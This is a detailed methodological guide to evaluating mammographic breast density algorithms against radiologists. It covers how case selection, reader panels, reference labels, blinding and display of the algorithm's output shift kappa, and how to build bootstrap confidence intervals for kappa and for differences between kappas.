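Suppose an algorithm has a kappa of 0.64 with radiologists on each of the presence, form and distribution of calcifications. The kappas among the ten academic radiologists were 0.82, 0.51 and 0.60, which also average 0.64. A developer who compared only the averages would report that the algorithm matched the radiologists. But it would be much worse at noticing calcifications, the step radiologists are least likely to get wrong.

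The comparison also depends on which published study is used. An algorithm's kappa of 0.40 on architectural distortion would be higher than the kappa among the ten academic radiologists but lower than that among Zarcaro and colleagues' three readers. As with density, the benchmark has to come from radiologists who labelled the same cases, and each lesion label needs its own benchmark.

All the kappas in this section come from studies that used BI-RADS editions before v2025. Minichetti and colleagues write that v2025 makes reporting more reproducible, but new reader studies are needed to measure by how much.

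Some of the older kappas should apply to v2025 better than others. The ten academic radiologists chose from a list that already combined round and punctate calcifications, as v2025 does, so their kappa of 0.51 for calcification form is a reasonable guide. For mass shape, studies that used editions before 2013 may be more useful than those that used the 2013 edition, because the earlier editions included a lobular shape, which v2025 has restored. The margin kappas are a less certain guide, since readers in those studies could choose "microlobulated", which v2025 has merged into "indistinct" for mammograms.

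## Setting up the study: cases, readers and the reference label

An algorithm's kappa with radiologists depends on how the study is set up. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston tested one breast density algorithm in three ways and got linear kappas of 0.67, 0.78 and 0.85. The radiologists who supplied the labels differed between tests, and in one test they had already seen the algorithm's answer. Every agreement study involves these choices and others about cases and readers, and most of them can change kappa by more than a real improvement in the algorithm would.

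### One algorithm, three kappas

Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning*, trained a neural network to predict the density category that the original radiologist had reported. They used 41,479 screening mammograms from 27,684 women, taken between January 2009 and May 2011. The table shows the network's kappas and the number of radiologists in each test, which comes from Yee's *AI effective for assessing breast density*.

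| Labels compared with the algorithm's | Mammograms | Radiologists | Linear kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 8,677 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Consensus of a reader study | 500 | 5 | 0.78 |
| Routine practice, with the algorithm's label on screen | 10,763 | 8 | 0.85 |

The kappa of 0.67 measures how well the algorithm predicts what one radiologist wrote in one report. The researchers kept these mammograms out of training, but the reports came from the same hospital as the training labels, so the algorithm could have learned that hospital's reporting habits. Each mammogram has a label from only one of the 12 radiologists. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from radiologists' inconsistency, which no algorithm could predict. Pairs of radiologists usually reach a linear kappa of 0.65 to 0.80, so 0.67 is near the bottom of the normal range.

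The researchers drew the 500 mammograms for the reader study at random from the 8,677, so the mix of densities should be similar. The rise from 0.67 to 0.78 therefore comes mainly from the reference standard, because a label that five radiologists settle together depends less on any one person's habits. Chance probably does not explain the whole rise, since Watanabe and colleagues report a confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.82 for the 0.78. But if the five radiologists recorded only the label they settled on, nobody can calculate how well they agreed with one another on these mammograms, so there is no benchmark for the 0.78.

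The kappa of 0.85 measures how rarely radiologists overruled the algorithm. In the clinic, the algorithm labelled each mammogram first, and the radiologist then accepted or rejected its label. According to the Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, radiologists accepted the algorithm's classification as dense or non-dense for 10,149 of the 10,763 mammograms, or 94%. This agreement isn't independent, because a radiologist who is torn between density categories B and C, and would have chosen C without the algorithm, may accept its B.

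In the invented table of 200 mammograms used earlier, the algorithm and the radiologist disagreed on 50, always by one category, and linear kappa was 0.70. If the radiologist had seen the algorithm's labels first and accepted them for half of those 50, linear kappa would have been about 0.85, although neither would have been any better at grading density.

In Boston, the rise in kappa from 0.67 to 0.85 means that weighted disagreement, relative to chance, fell by slightly more than half. The BI-RADS editions also differed. The clinic's radiologists worked in 2018, when the fifth edition was in force, while the algorithm had learned from fourth-edition reports, which should have lowered agreement. Yee's article nevertheless opens with the least independent result, the 94%, which it describes as the algorithm's agreement with experienced mammographers. Lehman and colleagues compared the three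 kappas using 5,000 bootstrap samples, which can show whether the kappas differ by more than chance but not why.

### Which cases

Consecutive or randomly chosen examinations give a kappa that applies to the clinic they came from, but they include few cases from rare categories. If 8% of women are in category D, a set of 500 consecutive examinations contains about 40 category D cases, and a set of 100 contains about eight.

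Very small test sets can leave whole categories almost untested. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning* (2024), the Czech company Carebot and its academic partners tested density software on 72 mammograms, with 18 in category A, 43 in B, 7 in C and 4 in D. Kappa was 0.708, with a confidence interval of 0.562 to 0.841. Only 11 of the women had dense breasts (C or D), so kappa mostly reflects how well the software separates A from B. The software classified 3 of the 4 category D cases correctly, and one more error would have lowered that from 75% to 50%.

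Researchers can avoid this by filling a quota for each category. The FDA (2025) summary for MammoScreen BD, density software from the French company Therapixel, describes a test set for one type of machine with 50 examinations in A, 200 in B, 200 in C and 50 in D. These round numbers suggest quotas, though mild ones, since 10% of the set is in D, compared with 9% of the software's training examinations. The equal numbers Anant and colleagues chose for digital mammograms differ much more from ordinary screening.

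The case mix can also change the apparent gap between two algorithms. Anant and colleagues repeated their comparison of digital and synthetic mammograms on test sets with 128 examinations in each category. The gap in accuracy at distinguishing dense from non-dense breasts shrank, but their overall conclusions did not change.

Researchers who fill quotas need someone's labels to choose the cases. If they use the original reports, some of the 50 "D" cases will be breasts that most radiologists would call C. The original radiologist would then appear to use D far more often than everyone else in the study. It is safer to select cases using the labels of someone who takes no further part in the comparison, and never the algorithm's labels.

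Kappa depends on how difficult the cases are as well as on their categories. Watanabe and colleagues drew 928 pairs of views at random, and their seven radiologists had a kappa of 0.77 with one another on dense versus non-dense. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces variability in breast density reporting* describes another study that Watanabe presented, in which seven radiologists read 792 mammograms, including many borderline ones. Their kappa was 0.60 for the same two categories. For four categories it was 0.35, compared with a linear kappa of 0.70 on the random set, though some of that larger gap could come from the weights. An algorithm would also have a lower kappa on the borderline set. Comparing it with the readers would still be fair, but neither figure would describe ordinary screening.

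Case selection also includes deciding what to exclude. Anant and colleagues used only examinations with a normal or benign result. Watanabe and colleagues excluded women with breast implants or a mastectomy and examinations with missing views, which reduced 10,327 women to 9,324 before they drew their sample. These exclusions are reasonable, but the resulting kappa doesn't measure agreement on the excluded cases.

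The algorithm and the readers also have to label the same thing. A routine report gives one density category for both breasts, whereas Watanabe and colleagues had readers grade each breast separately. A study that mixes the two kinds of label will count some real differences between a woman's breasts as errors. Researchers need to say how many women the images came from, because a woman's two breasts usually have similar density and aren't independent cases.

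### How many readers, and which ones

A study with two readers has only one reader–reader kappa, which depends largely on who those readers are. In *Mammographic breast density classification using a deep neural network*, for example, Kaiser, Fieselmann and Vesal (2019) had 32 radiologists label 600 screening examinations as dense or not dense. Pairs of radiologists agreed on 83% of examinations on average, but one pair agreed on only 50.5% and another on 97.5%.

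Kaiser and colleagues also compared each radiologist with the panel majority. The radiologists' kappas ranged from 0.47 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.77, and the algorithm's was 0.75. With 32 radiologists, they could reasonably call the algorithm about average. With only one, they might have found it far better or far worse than a radiologist. More cases would not have solved this problem, because one radiologist's readings cannot show how much radiologists differ, whether the study has 600 examinations or 6,000.

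Suppose a study can collect 2,000 labels. Two readers who each label 1,000 mammograms provide one pair to compare, and five readers who each label 400 provide ten. The five-reader plan is usually better for judging an algorithm against radiologists in general, because readers differ so much. The two-reader plan is better if the main question is about a rare category, such as D, and the conclusions only need to apply to those two readers.

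Researchers can also split the work among readers. In *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, three of the seven readers graded each group of women, which took 6,000 readings of single breasts instead of the 14,000 needed for all seven to read everything. But each group gives a noisy estimate. Fleiss' kappa for category A, for example, ranged from 0.21 in one group to 0.87 in another. Chang (2020) recruited readers at the ACR's annual meeting to evaluate a density algorithm. A conference can supply many readers quickly, but researchers have less control over the readers' experience and reading conditions.

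The readers should resemble the radiologists who will use the algorithm. Robertson and colleagues reviewed a Korean study of 1,000 women that used Volpara, a program that estimates the volume of dense tissue. For classifying breasts as dense or non-dense, the program had a kappa of 0.83 (0.80 to 0.87) with two breast imaging experts and 0.73 (0.68 to 0.77) with two general radiologists. These intervals don't overlap, so Robertson and colleagues' conclusion from three studies, that readers' experience doesn't affect agreement with software, seems too strong.

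In 11 of the 26 studies in the review, the authors had developed the software or had ties to its manufacturer. Developers have an interest in choices that raise kappa, such as how to build the reference standard, though this doesn't make their kappas wrong.

### Which label to score against

The original report is the easiest reference standard to obtain, because the labels already exist in large numbers. It works well for training an algorithm and for checking whether it can imitate a clinic's readings, but it is a poor basis for claiming that an algorithm agrees better than radiologists do.

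In *Deep Learning Models for Automated Assessment of Breast Density*, the networks had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 to 0.66 with the category assigned in the clinic, while the seven study readers had kappas of 0.31 to 0.50 with one another. However, the networks had been trained on labels from the same clinic, and the study readers had not. Volpara, which had not been trained on those labels either, had a kappa of 0.33 with the clinic's category and 0.34 on average with the study readers. The clinic's labels were therefore no easier for an outside program to match than the readers' labels, and much of the networks' higher agreement probably came from learning how that clinic assigns categories. A fair test would compare the networks with each of the seven readers on the same breasts.

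Researchers can instead ask one or more study readers for new labels. They often call the result a "consensus", but the word covers very different procedures.

Murillo-Ortiz, Padierna and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Comercially Available AI-CAD Solution*, tested a commercial program on mammograms from Mexican women. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and when they disagreed the researchers used the more experienced radiologist's label. The reference label, which they call a consensus, is therefore always the same as the more experienced radiologist's. For breast density, the program's kappa was 0.47 for the left breast and 0.45 for the right, in 2,182 examinations. The researchers give no kappa between the two radiologists, so we can't tell whether 0.47 is poor or about what a second radiologist would have achieved.

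Murillo-Ortiz and colleagues also call the agreement "substantial" based on a chi-square test, but that test shows only that the two sets of labels are related, which they can be even when agreement is weak. For the final assessment, they compared a higher-risk group, categories 4 and 5, with categories 1 to 3. The radiologists put 257 of 2,390 women in the higher-risk group, and the program put 840 there. The published counts give 72% agreement and a kappa of only 0.26.

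A panel majority needs at least three readers. Therapixel tested MammoScreen BD against the majority label of five radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience, using quadratically weighted kappa.

| Type of machine | Examinations | Quadratic kappa (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 1,155 | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.91) |
| Hologic Envision | 500 | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |
| GE | 490 | 0.93 (0.91 to 0.95) |

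The software passed if the lower end of each interval was above 0.85. The FDA cleared the updated version in August 2025. Both the quadratic weights and the majority label raise kappa, as they did for the three Dutch radiologists. The summary doesn't report how well the five radiologists agreed with each other, so the results show that the software met a fixed target but not how it compares with a radiologist.

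A panel can also fail to produce a majority, for example if two of five readers choose B, two choose C and one chooses D. Watanabe and colleagues avoided this by using the median of their seven readers' labels, which always exists for an odd number of readers and an ordered scale. The median in the example is C. Researchers need to choose such a rule before they see the algorithm's labels.

The choice of panel members can raise kappa further. Magni, Interlenghi and colleagues (2022), in *Development and Validation of an AI-driven Mammographic Breast Density Classification Tool*, trained a network on the majority label of seven radiologists, then tested it on 197 women from another centre against a panel of three of the seven. The network matched the panel on 178 women for dense versus non-dense, with a kappa of 0.807. But these three were the radiologists whose labels had been closest to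 the majority of the seven, so they were the most likely to share the standard the network had learned. The other four might have given a lower kappa, and a panel of new radiologists would have been a harder and more useful test.

A true consensus label comes from discussion. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, five radiologists labelled every case independently and then discussed the ones on which they disagreed. This order adds little work and preserves the reader–reader kappa, which could not have been measured if the radiologists had discussed the cases from the start. One weakness is that the same consensus session supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the algorithm learned the conventions of the panel whose labels were later used to test it. In any discussion, one confident or senior reader can also sway the others.

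An algorithm looks best when the study keeps only the cases on which readers agree. Carebot's researchers started with 122 mammograms and dropped the 50 that two radiologists had put in different density categories. The software matched the radiologists on 59 of the remaining 72, or 82%.

On each of the 50 dropped mammograms, the software could have matched at most one of the two radiologists, so its average agreement with them over all 122 couldn't have been higher than (59 + 25)/122, or 69%. The dropped cases are also likely to be the borderline ones, where density software would be most useful. The researchers dropped cases from the training data in the same way, losing 3,165 of 8,295 examinations.

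The researchers compared five other radiologists with the same 72 labels, so the exclusions helped those readers too. The best of them had a kappa of 0.800, and the software, with a kappa of 0.708, did better than the other four. With so few cases, however, the interval around the software's kappa includes the best radiologist's.

### Blinding and washout

In a study of independent agreement, each reader labels the images without seeing the other readers' labels, the original report or the algorithm's output. For example, in *Diagnostic accuracy of automated ACR BI-RADS breast density classification*, Sexauer, Hejduk and colleagues (2023) had two blinded radiologists read the test images. Researchers should state what the readers were blinded to, since "blinded" may mean only that they didn't know the patient's diagnosis.

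Many studies also test whether the algorithm helps radiologists by having the same readers label the images twice, once with the algorithm's label and once without it. A gap between the two sessions, called a washout, gives readers time to forget the images. Watanabe and colleagues used four weeks. Without a washout, readers may repeat their earlier labels, which makes the algorithm's help look smaller than it is and the readers look more consistent than they are.

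All seven of their readers worked unaided in the first session, so none had seen the algorithm's labels when they supplied the benchmark. But they had more practice by the second session, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the algorithm. Researchers can fix this by having half the readers start with the algorithm, but then those readers may remember some of its labels when they work unaided. If the main aim is to compare the algorithm with radiologists, it is better to have everyone read unaided first.

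In the aided session, the readers saw the algorithm's label and said whether they agreed with it. Five of the seven agreed on at least 97% of the pairs. When they worked unaided, even the median of all seven readers' labels had matched the algorithm's label on only 89%.

The five readers who agreed with the algorithm most often also cut their reading time by 14% to 63%. Another reader, who rejected its label on 19% of the pairs, took 24% longer than before. A radiologist with many mammograms to read therefore has a practical reason to accept a borderline label.

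Robertson and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by several radiology societies on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's decision over a person's. The risk may increase when radiologists are tired. A biopsy can't show that a breast density label is wrong, so radiologists in a clinic rarely find out that they should have overruled the algorithm.

### How a displayed label changes radiologists' own

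The best evidence that an algorithm shifts radiologists' labels in practice comes from *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (2022), by Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom, Lehman and colleagues. They compared consecutive screening mammograms from January to September 2017 with those from the same months of 2019, using 85,124 mammograms from three sites. Two of the sites started using a density algorithm in 2018, and the third never did.

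| Site | Density algorithm | Odds of a dense label, 2019 against 2017 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A, academic practice | From 2018 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| B, community practice | From 2018 | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.93) |
| C, community practice | Never | 1.13 (1.01 to 1.27) |

If each site had called 45% of mammograms dense in 2017, these ratios would put the 2019 figures at about 43% for A, 40% for B and 48% for C. The rise at site C suggests that the falls at A and B weren't part of a general trend. But C is only one site, and the researchers did not assign the algorithm at random, so something else could have changed at any of the three.

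The algorithm may have shifted radiologists towards an older standard. The sites probably ran the network that Lehman and colleagues had trained. If so, it had learned from reports written before the fifth edition, and radiologists tend to call more breasts dense under that edition. Dontchos and colleagues suggest that accurate density labels could help health systems use extra scans more appropriately. They found fewer dense labels, but their data don't show whether the labels became more accurate.

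Once a clinic installs density software, its reports are no longer an independent reference standard for agreement studies. A researcher who tests a new algorithm against reports written at site B in 2019 is partly testing it against the older algorithm. If the new algorithm was also trained on those reports, it will have learned the older one's tendencies.

Researchers at Yale trained a density model on more than 33,000 mammograms with radiologists' reports, according to AuntMinnie's *AI, radiologists match when it comes to classifying breast density*. Radiologists reading screening mammograms then saw the model's density category in a window that opened automatically, so their agreement with the model has the same weakness as the 0.85 in Boston, even though the article's title suggests a match.

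A clinic can still measure independent agreement in routine work. It can store the algorithm's labels for a few months without showing them, or show each label only after the radiologist has recorded their own. It could also hide the labels on a random sample of examinations. The difference in kappa between examinations with hidden labels and those with displayed labels would then estimate how far radiologists defer to the algorithm.

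### Fixing the algorithm before the test

Density software often has settings that change its labels. *Comparison of three algorithms to measure breast density on mammograms*, published in 2026, includes a table of about 61,500 women whom Volpara graded twice, once with cut-offs for the fourth edition of BI-RADS and once with cut-offs for the fifth. The two settings gave the same category to only 73% of women, and the counts give an unweighted kappa of 0.62. That is about the level of agreement between two radiologists, although only the setting differed.

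Most of the changes were between categories A and B. Of the 20,400 women in A under the older setting, 13,806 moved to B under the newer one. Only about 3% of all the women switched between dense and non-dense. If the software and the readers used different editions, the four-category kappa could therefore fall sharply while the two-category kappa barely changed. Researchers should record the software version and the edition, and shouldn't try several settings on the test cases and report only the best result.

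Studies of general-purpose language models that accept images need to fix even more details in advance. They need to give the models and the radiologists the same written definitions, as the 2026 comparison described earlier did, and report the exact model version and instructions, since changing either can change the labels. A model can give different answers each time it is shown the same image, so researchers should decide beforehand whether to use one answer or the most common of several. If the test images come from a public collection, the model's training data may have included both the images and their labels.

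### Design choices and how to spot them

The table lists choices that affect the algorithm–reader kappa, and the signs of each in a published paper.

| Design choice | Usual effect on kappa | Signs in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists see the algorithm's label before choosing their own | Raises it, often by a lot | "Accepted", "aided" or "clinical implementation" |
| Reference labels come from a clinic that already uses density software | Raises it if the two programs are similar | Examinations dated after the software's introduction |
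| Test labels come from the same hospital or panel as the training labels | Raises it | A "held-out" test set with no outside readers |
| Panel majority or consensus as the reference | Raises it compared with a single reader | "Ground truth", "mode", "median" or "consensus" |
| Senior reader's label decides disagreements between two readers | None, compared with using the senior reader alone | A rule for disagreements that names the more experienced reader |
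| Researchers drop cases on which readers disagree | Raises it | Fewer cases in the analysis than in the collection |
| Panel members chosen because they agree with the majority | Raises it | Readers selected after an earlier round of labelling |
| Quotas that add A and D cases | Raises weighted kappa | Equal or round numbers in each category |
| Many borderline cases | Lowers it | "Challenging" cases, or an unusually low reader–reader kappa |
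| Only one or two readers | Could raise or lower it | One reader–reader kappa, or none |
| Software and readers use different BI-RADS editions | Usually lowers it, mainly for four categories | No edition or software version given |

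## Building a bootstrap interval for kappa

The algorithm and the radiologist in the invented table of 200 mammograms had a kappa of 0.62. A different 200 women from the same clinic would give a slightly different kappa, even if both raters worked the same way. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that variation is likely to be. Coverage is the percentage of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true kappa, which is the value for all women like those in the study. A good method has a coverage of about 95%.

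### The quick formula

For a first estimate, researchers can calculate a standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a sample's kappa and the true one:

SE = √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e)

With an observed agreement of 0.75, a chance agreement of 0.347 and 200 mammograms, the standard error is 0.047. The 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.53 to 0.71. The formula for this standard error treats chance agreement as known, although researchers estimate it from the same 200 mammograms. The longer formula that Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt published in 1969 accounts for the estimation and also gives 0.047 here.

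The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so a study needs four times as many mammograms to halve the width. The table assumes that agreement and label frequencies stay the same.

| Mammograms | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.094 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.066 | 0.49 to 0.75 |
| 200 | 0.047 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| 800 | 0.023 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
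| 3,200 | 0.012 | 0.59 to 0.64 |

The interval also depends on the label. For category D against the rest, the same 200 mammograms gave a kappa of 0.63, with a standard error of about 0.10 and an interval from about 0.43 to 0.83. Only 24 of the women received a D rating from either rater, so the ratings of a few women strongly affect kappa.

The formula works badly when kappa is close to 1 or the sample is small. *A bootstrap method for comparing correlated kappa coefficients*, by Vanbelle and Albert, describes a radiologist who looked for blood clots on CT scans of 107 patients. The radiologist's kappa with ultrasound was 0.95, with a standard error of 0.053, so the formula would give an upper limit of 1.05, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

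Vierkant explains in *A SAS Macro for Calculating Bootstrapped Confidence Intervals About a Kappa Coefficient* that kappa can't exceed 1, so when the true value is high, sample estimates can fall far below it but only a little above. The formula's interval still extends the same distance on both sides of the estimate. In Vierkant's invented example of 24 cases, weighted kappa was 0.78. The formula gave an interval of 0.58 to 0.99, while a bootstrap gave 0.53 to 0.96.

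### Resampling the women

The bootstrap uses the women in the study as a stand-in for the whole population. A computer draws thousands of new samples from them and calculates kappa in each one. For a study in which each woman has one mammogram, the steps are:

1. List the women, each with all of her labels, from the algorithm and from every radiologist.
2. Draw 200 women at random with replacement, which means putting each woman back before the next draw.
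3. Make a new table from these 200 and recompute p_o, p_e and κ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the kappas and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the interval.

Because of the replacement, some women appear two or more times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all. One resample of the 200 mammograms might look like this:

| Algorithm's category | Radiologist: A | Radiologist: B | Radiologist: C | Radiologist: D | Total |
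|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| B | 5 | 69 | 9 | 0 | 83 |
| C | 0 | 16 | 61 | 4 | 81 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Total | 16 | 93 | 75 | 16 | 200 |

The two raters agree on 153 of the mammograms in this resample, so p_o is 0.765. Chance agreement is 0.359, and kappa is (0.765 − 0.359)/(1 − 0.359), or 0.63, compared with 0.62 in the original sample. One resample gives little information about how much kappa varies from sample to sample, but the spread across several thousand resamples shows this variation.

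The program has to recompute chance agreement for each resample, because the label frequencies change too. If it had kept the original 0.347, this resample would have given a kappa of 0.64. For category D against the rest, keeping the original chance agreement would have given 0.73 instead of 0.70.

*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) examines this shortcut for alpha, a relative of kappa. The bootstrap that researchers customarily use for alpha holds the chance term fixed. Its coverage was good when agreement was low but fell very quickly as agreement rose.

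Many programs run 1,000 resamples, which Vanbelle and Albert consider enough for comparing two kappas. Lehman and colleagues used 5,000 in Boston. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, suggest 9,999 as a default. With that number, the limits are the 250th and 9,750th sorted values, so the program doesn't have to average two neighbours. The calculation usually takes seconds, which leaves little reason to use fewer. More resamples make the limits steadier from one run to the next, but they don't make up for having too few women.

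Small samples can also produce resamples in which a rare category is missing. Vierkant's program drops any resample for which the software can't calculate kappa, which can happen when one rater has no cases in a category. In the Czech test set of 72 mammograms, only four were in category D, and about 1.6% of resamples would contain none of them.

Kappa can still be calculated when a category is missing from a resample, because that category adds nothing to observed or chance agreement. A program that uses a fixed list of four categories can therefore keep these resamples. Kappa is undefined only if both raters give every case the same single label, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Researchers should report how many resamples they dropped.

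A rare label can make the interval unstable even if the program drops nothing. The two veterinary examiners with a kappa of 0.18 agreed on a fail for only one of 60 dogs. That dog is missing from about 36% of resamples, and kappa can't be above zero in any of them. So the bootstrap interval must include zero, and its limits depend heavily on one dog.

### The bias-corrected interval

If the resampled kappas are centred on the original kappa, about half of them are below it. A skewed distribution can shift that share. The bias-corrected percentile method uses the share to adjust which percentiles become the endpoints of the interval.

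Suppose 54% of the resampled kappas are below the original. On a standard normal curve, 54% of the area lies below 0.10, a number called z₀. The method doubles z₀ to 0.20 and adds it to both −1.96 and 1.96, giving −1.76 and 2.16, which correspond to the 3.9th and 98.5th percentiles. The researcher takes the kappas at those percentiles from the sorted list, instead of those at the 2.5th and 97.5th. If exactly half the kappas are below the original, z₀ is 0 and the percentiles stay the same. In Vierkant's example, the correction moved the interval only from 0.53–0.96 to 0.52–0.96.

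The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) version also allows the spread of the kappa estimates to change with the true kappa. The program leaves out each woman in turn, recalculates kappa, and uses the skewness of the results to adjust the percentiles again.

The BCa interval is not always more reliable than the simpler percentile interval. André and colleagues simulated populations with known true performance from the results of 19 models on each of 24 medical imaging tasks, then drew 10,000 samples of each size. The percentile interval was the most dependable across settings. BCa had better coverage for some measures in small samples but performed badly for medians. The evidence is indirect because their measures didn't include kappa. For a study with a few hundred women, the percentile interval is a sensible default. If the BCa interval is very different, the sample is probably too small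 or too lopsided for either to be accurate.

Vanbelle and Albert check for bias with a rule from a textbook by Efron and Tibshirani. They subtract the original kappa from the average of the resampled kappas and ignore the difference if it is no more than a quarter of the standard error. In their examples, the difference was less than a tenth of the standard error.

### When the percentile interval is too narrow

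Percentile intervals tend to be too narrow when a label is rare. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested them on F1, a common classifier score calculated the same way as the single-label agreement that Feinstein and Cicchetti suggested reporting. In the simulations, 10% of cases belonged to the category, close to the 9% in category D in the invented table. With 30 to 100 cases, the 95% intervals rarely covered the true value even 90% of the time. With 100 to 300 cases, coverage was often still below 95%.

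These results should be a fair guide to kappa for a rare label. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* (Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues, 2017) shows that two-category kappa approaches F1 as the number of cases both raters call negative grows. For category D in the invented table, the two are close, with F1 at 0.67 and kappa at 0.63.

Anglin's remedy is to add one made-up case to each cell of the two-by-two table before resampling. This raised coverage to 95% in almost every simulation. For category D, it would change the table from 12, 6, 6 and 176 to 13, 7, 7 and 177, and lower the kappa at the centre of the resamples from 0.63 to 0.61. Anglin did not test the method on kappa, so a study that uses it should also report the ordinary interval.

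### Draw women, not breasts or images

The bootstrap assumes that the units it resamples are independent. Readings of a woman's two breasts are not independent, and neither are readings of the two views of one breast. If a study resamples breasts or views separately, it counts nearly the same information several times, and the interval comes out too narrow.

*Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) describes the clustered bootstrap, which avoids this. The program draws women with replacement and keeps all the data for each woman drawn. If a woman is drawn twice, both her breasts appear twice, with every rater's labels. The number of breasts may vary slightly between resamples, for example because some women have had a mastectomy.

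The problem is larger when cases from the same woman are more alike. Vanbelle and Anglin both use a rough formula for the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of cases per woman and ρ measures their similarity from 0 to 1. Suppose 200 women each contribute two breasts and ρ is 0.7. The design effect is then 1.7, so the 400 breasts provide about as much information as 235 independent ones, and the standard error is about 1.3 (√1.7) times what a naive calculation would give.

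Vanbelle simulated studies with 20, 30 or 100 clusters of two to four items. When items in the same cluster had a kappa above 0.3 with each other, ignoring the clusters led to false findings of a difference between kappas far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

The problem is more serious for lesions, because a few patients may contribute many of them. Carpentier and colleagues report a study of full-body MRI scans in 84 children. Two radiologists found 249 distinct lesions, 17 of them in one child, and both radiologists reported 173 of the 249. The researchers' version of kappa was 0.82, with an interval of 0.74 to 0.89 when they resampled children. Their formula for independent findings gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.86 for the same counts, which is about half as wide.

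Some programs also resample cases within each cluster. In Anglin's simulations, this hierarchical bootstrap was too conservative with about three texts per person but was the better choice with about 30. With two breasts or four views per woman, the cluster bootstrap should be enough.

The resampling should also match how the researchers chose their cases. If a test set has quotas, such as 50 women in D out of 500, a new study of the same design would again have exactly 50 women in D, whereas ordinary resamples would usually have between about 37 and 63. The program should therefore resample women separately within each quota group, defined by the labels used to select them.

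### Should the readers be drawn too?

A bootstrap interval made by resampling women reflects how much kappa would vary if the same radiologists read mammograms of new women. That is enough for conclusions about those radiologists, but if a study draws conclusions about radiologists in general, its readers are also a sample, and the interval leaves out the variation between them.

Drawing readers with replacement in each resample, and then women, can inflate the average kappa between readers. The same reader can be drawn more than once, and the copies always agree perfectly. With three readers, any two draws are the same person a third of the time. If the true average kappa between readers is 0.60 and the program counts these self-pairs as 1, the average in the resamples rises to about 0.73. With five readers it rises to 0.68.

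Bove, Conti and Marella (2019), in *An ordinal measure of interrater absolute agreement*, tested this kind of resampling on a measure of the spread of raters' scores. They sampled 7 raters from a population of 28, and 50 of the 150 cases. The percentile interval covered the true value 92.8% of the time, which seems acceptable, but every miss made the raters look more alike than they were. Two other bootstrap intervals computed from the same resamples covered the true value only about a quarter of the time.

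Leaving out self-pairs removes the false agreement, but three readers are still too few. The kappas given earlier were 0.75 for radiologists A and B, 0.55 for A and C, and 0.50 for B and C. Resampling these readers, with the women held fixed, can produce only four averages: 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.75. About one resample in nine contains the same reader three times, so it has no pairs to average. The interval would run from 0.50 to 0.75, the lowest and highest kappas in the study. Five readers give more combinations, but one unusual reader can still determine the limits.

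With three to five readers, it is better to resample only the women and say that the interval applies to these readers. The researchers can show the variation between readers by listing the kappa for every pair and recalculating the average with each reader left out. Even among the 19 radiologists in the density study by Gard and colleagues, one unusual reader noticeably lowered the average.

The same issue arises in routine data, where each mammogram has one radiologist's label. The Boston hospital's clinical test covered 10,763 mammograms but only eight radiologists. An interval that treats the mammograms as independent would be very narrow and of little use for predicting agreement with a ninth radiologist. Resampling whole radiologists, with all their mammograms, better reflects this uncertainty, but eight is a small sample. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, the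 ordinary clustered bootstrap interval contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

### The interval for a difference

To compare an algorithm with radiologists, researchers need an interval for the difference between two kappas. Both kappas usually come from the same women and often share a reader. For example, the kappa between the algorithm and radiologist 1 and the kappa between radiologists 1 and 2 both use radiologist 1's labels. If a sample happens to include many borderline breasts, both kappas are likely to fall, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the sampling error.

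Standard formulas for comparing kappas from two separate groups of patients ignore the correlation between kappas computed on the same women. McKenzie, Mackinnon and colleagues (1996), in *Comparing correlated kappas by resampling*, noted that researchers had no satisfactory method for kappas from the same sample, and proposed the bootstrap. In each round, the program resamples the women once, computes both kappas from that resample, and records the difference. After several thousand rounds, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences form the 95% interval. If it excludes zero, the two kappas differ by more than sampling error would easily explain.

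Checking whether two separate intervals overlap doesn't establish whether the kappas differ. Suppose the algorithm–radiologist kappa is 0.62 with a standard error of 0.047, and the kappa between two radiologists on the same 200 women is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.042. The separate intervals, 0.53 to 0.71 and 0.64 to 0.80, overlap. If the two kappas had a correlation of 0.6 across samples, the standard error of the difference would be 0.040, and the interval for the difference of 0.10 would be about 0.02 to 0.18. With no correlation, it would be −0.02 to 0.22. Whether the interval includes zero therefore depends on the correlation, which the separate intervals don't show and the paired bootstrap takes into account automatically.

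In the depression study that McKenzie and colleagues used as an example, fifty patients took two screening questionnaires, which had kappas of 0.54 and 0.75 with a doctor's diagnosis. Although this difference is large, its bootstrap interval included zero. When Vanbelle and Albert reanalysed the data, their test statistic implied a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference, which gives an interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.48. Treating the two kappas as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.18.

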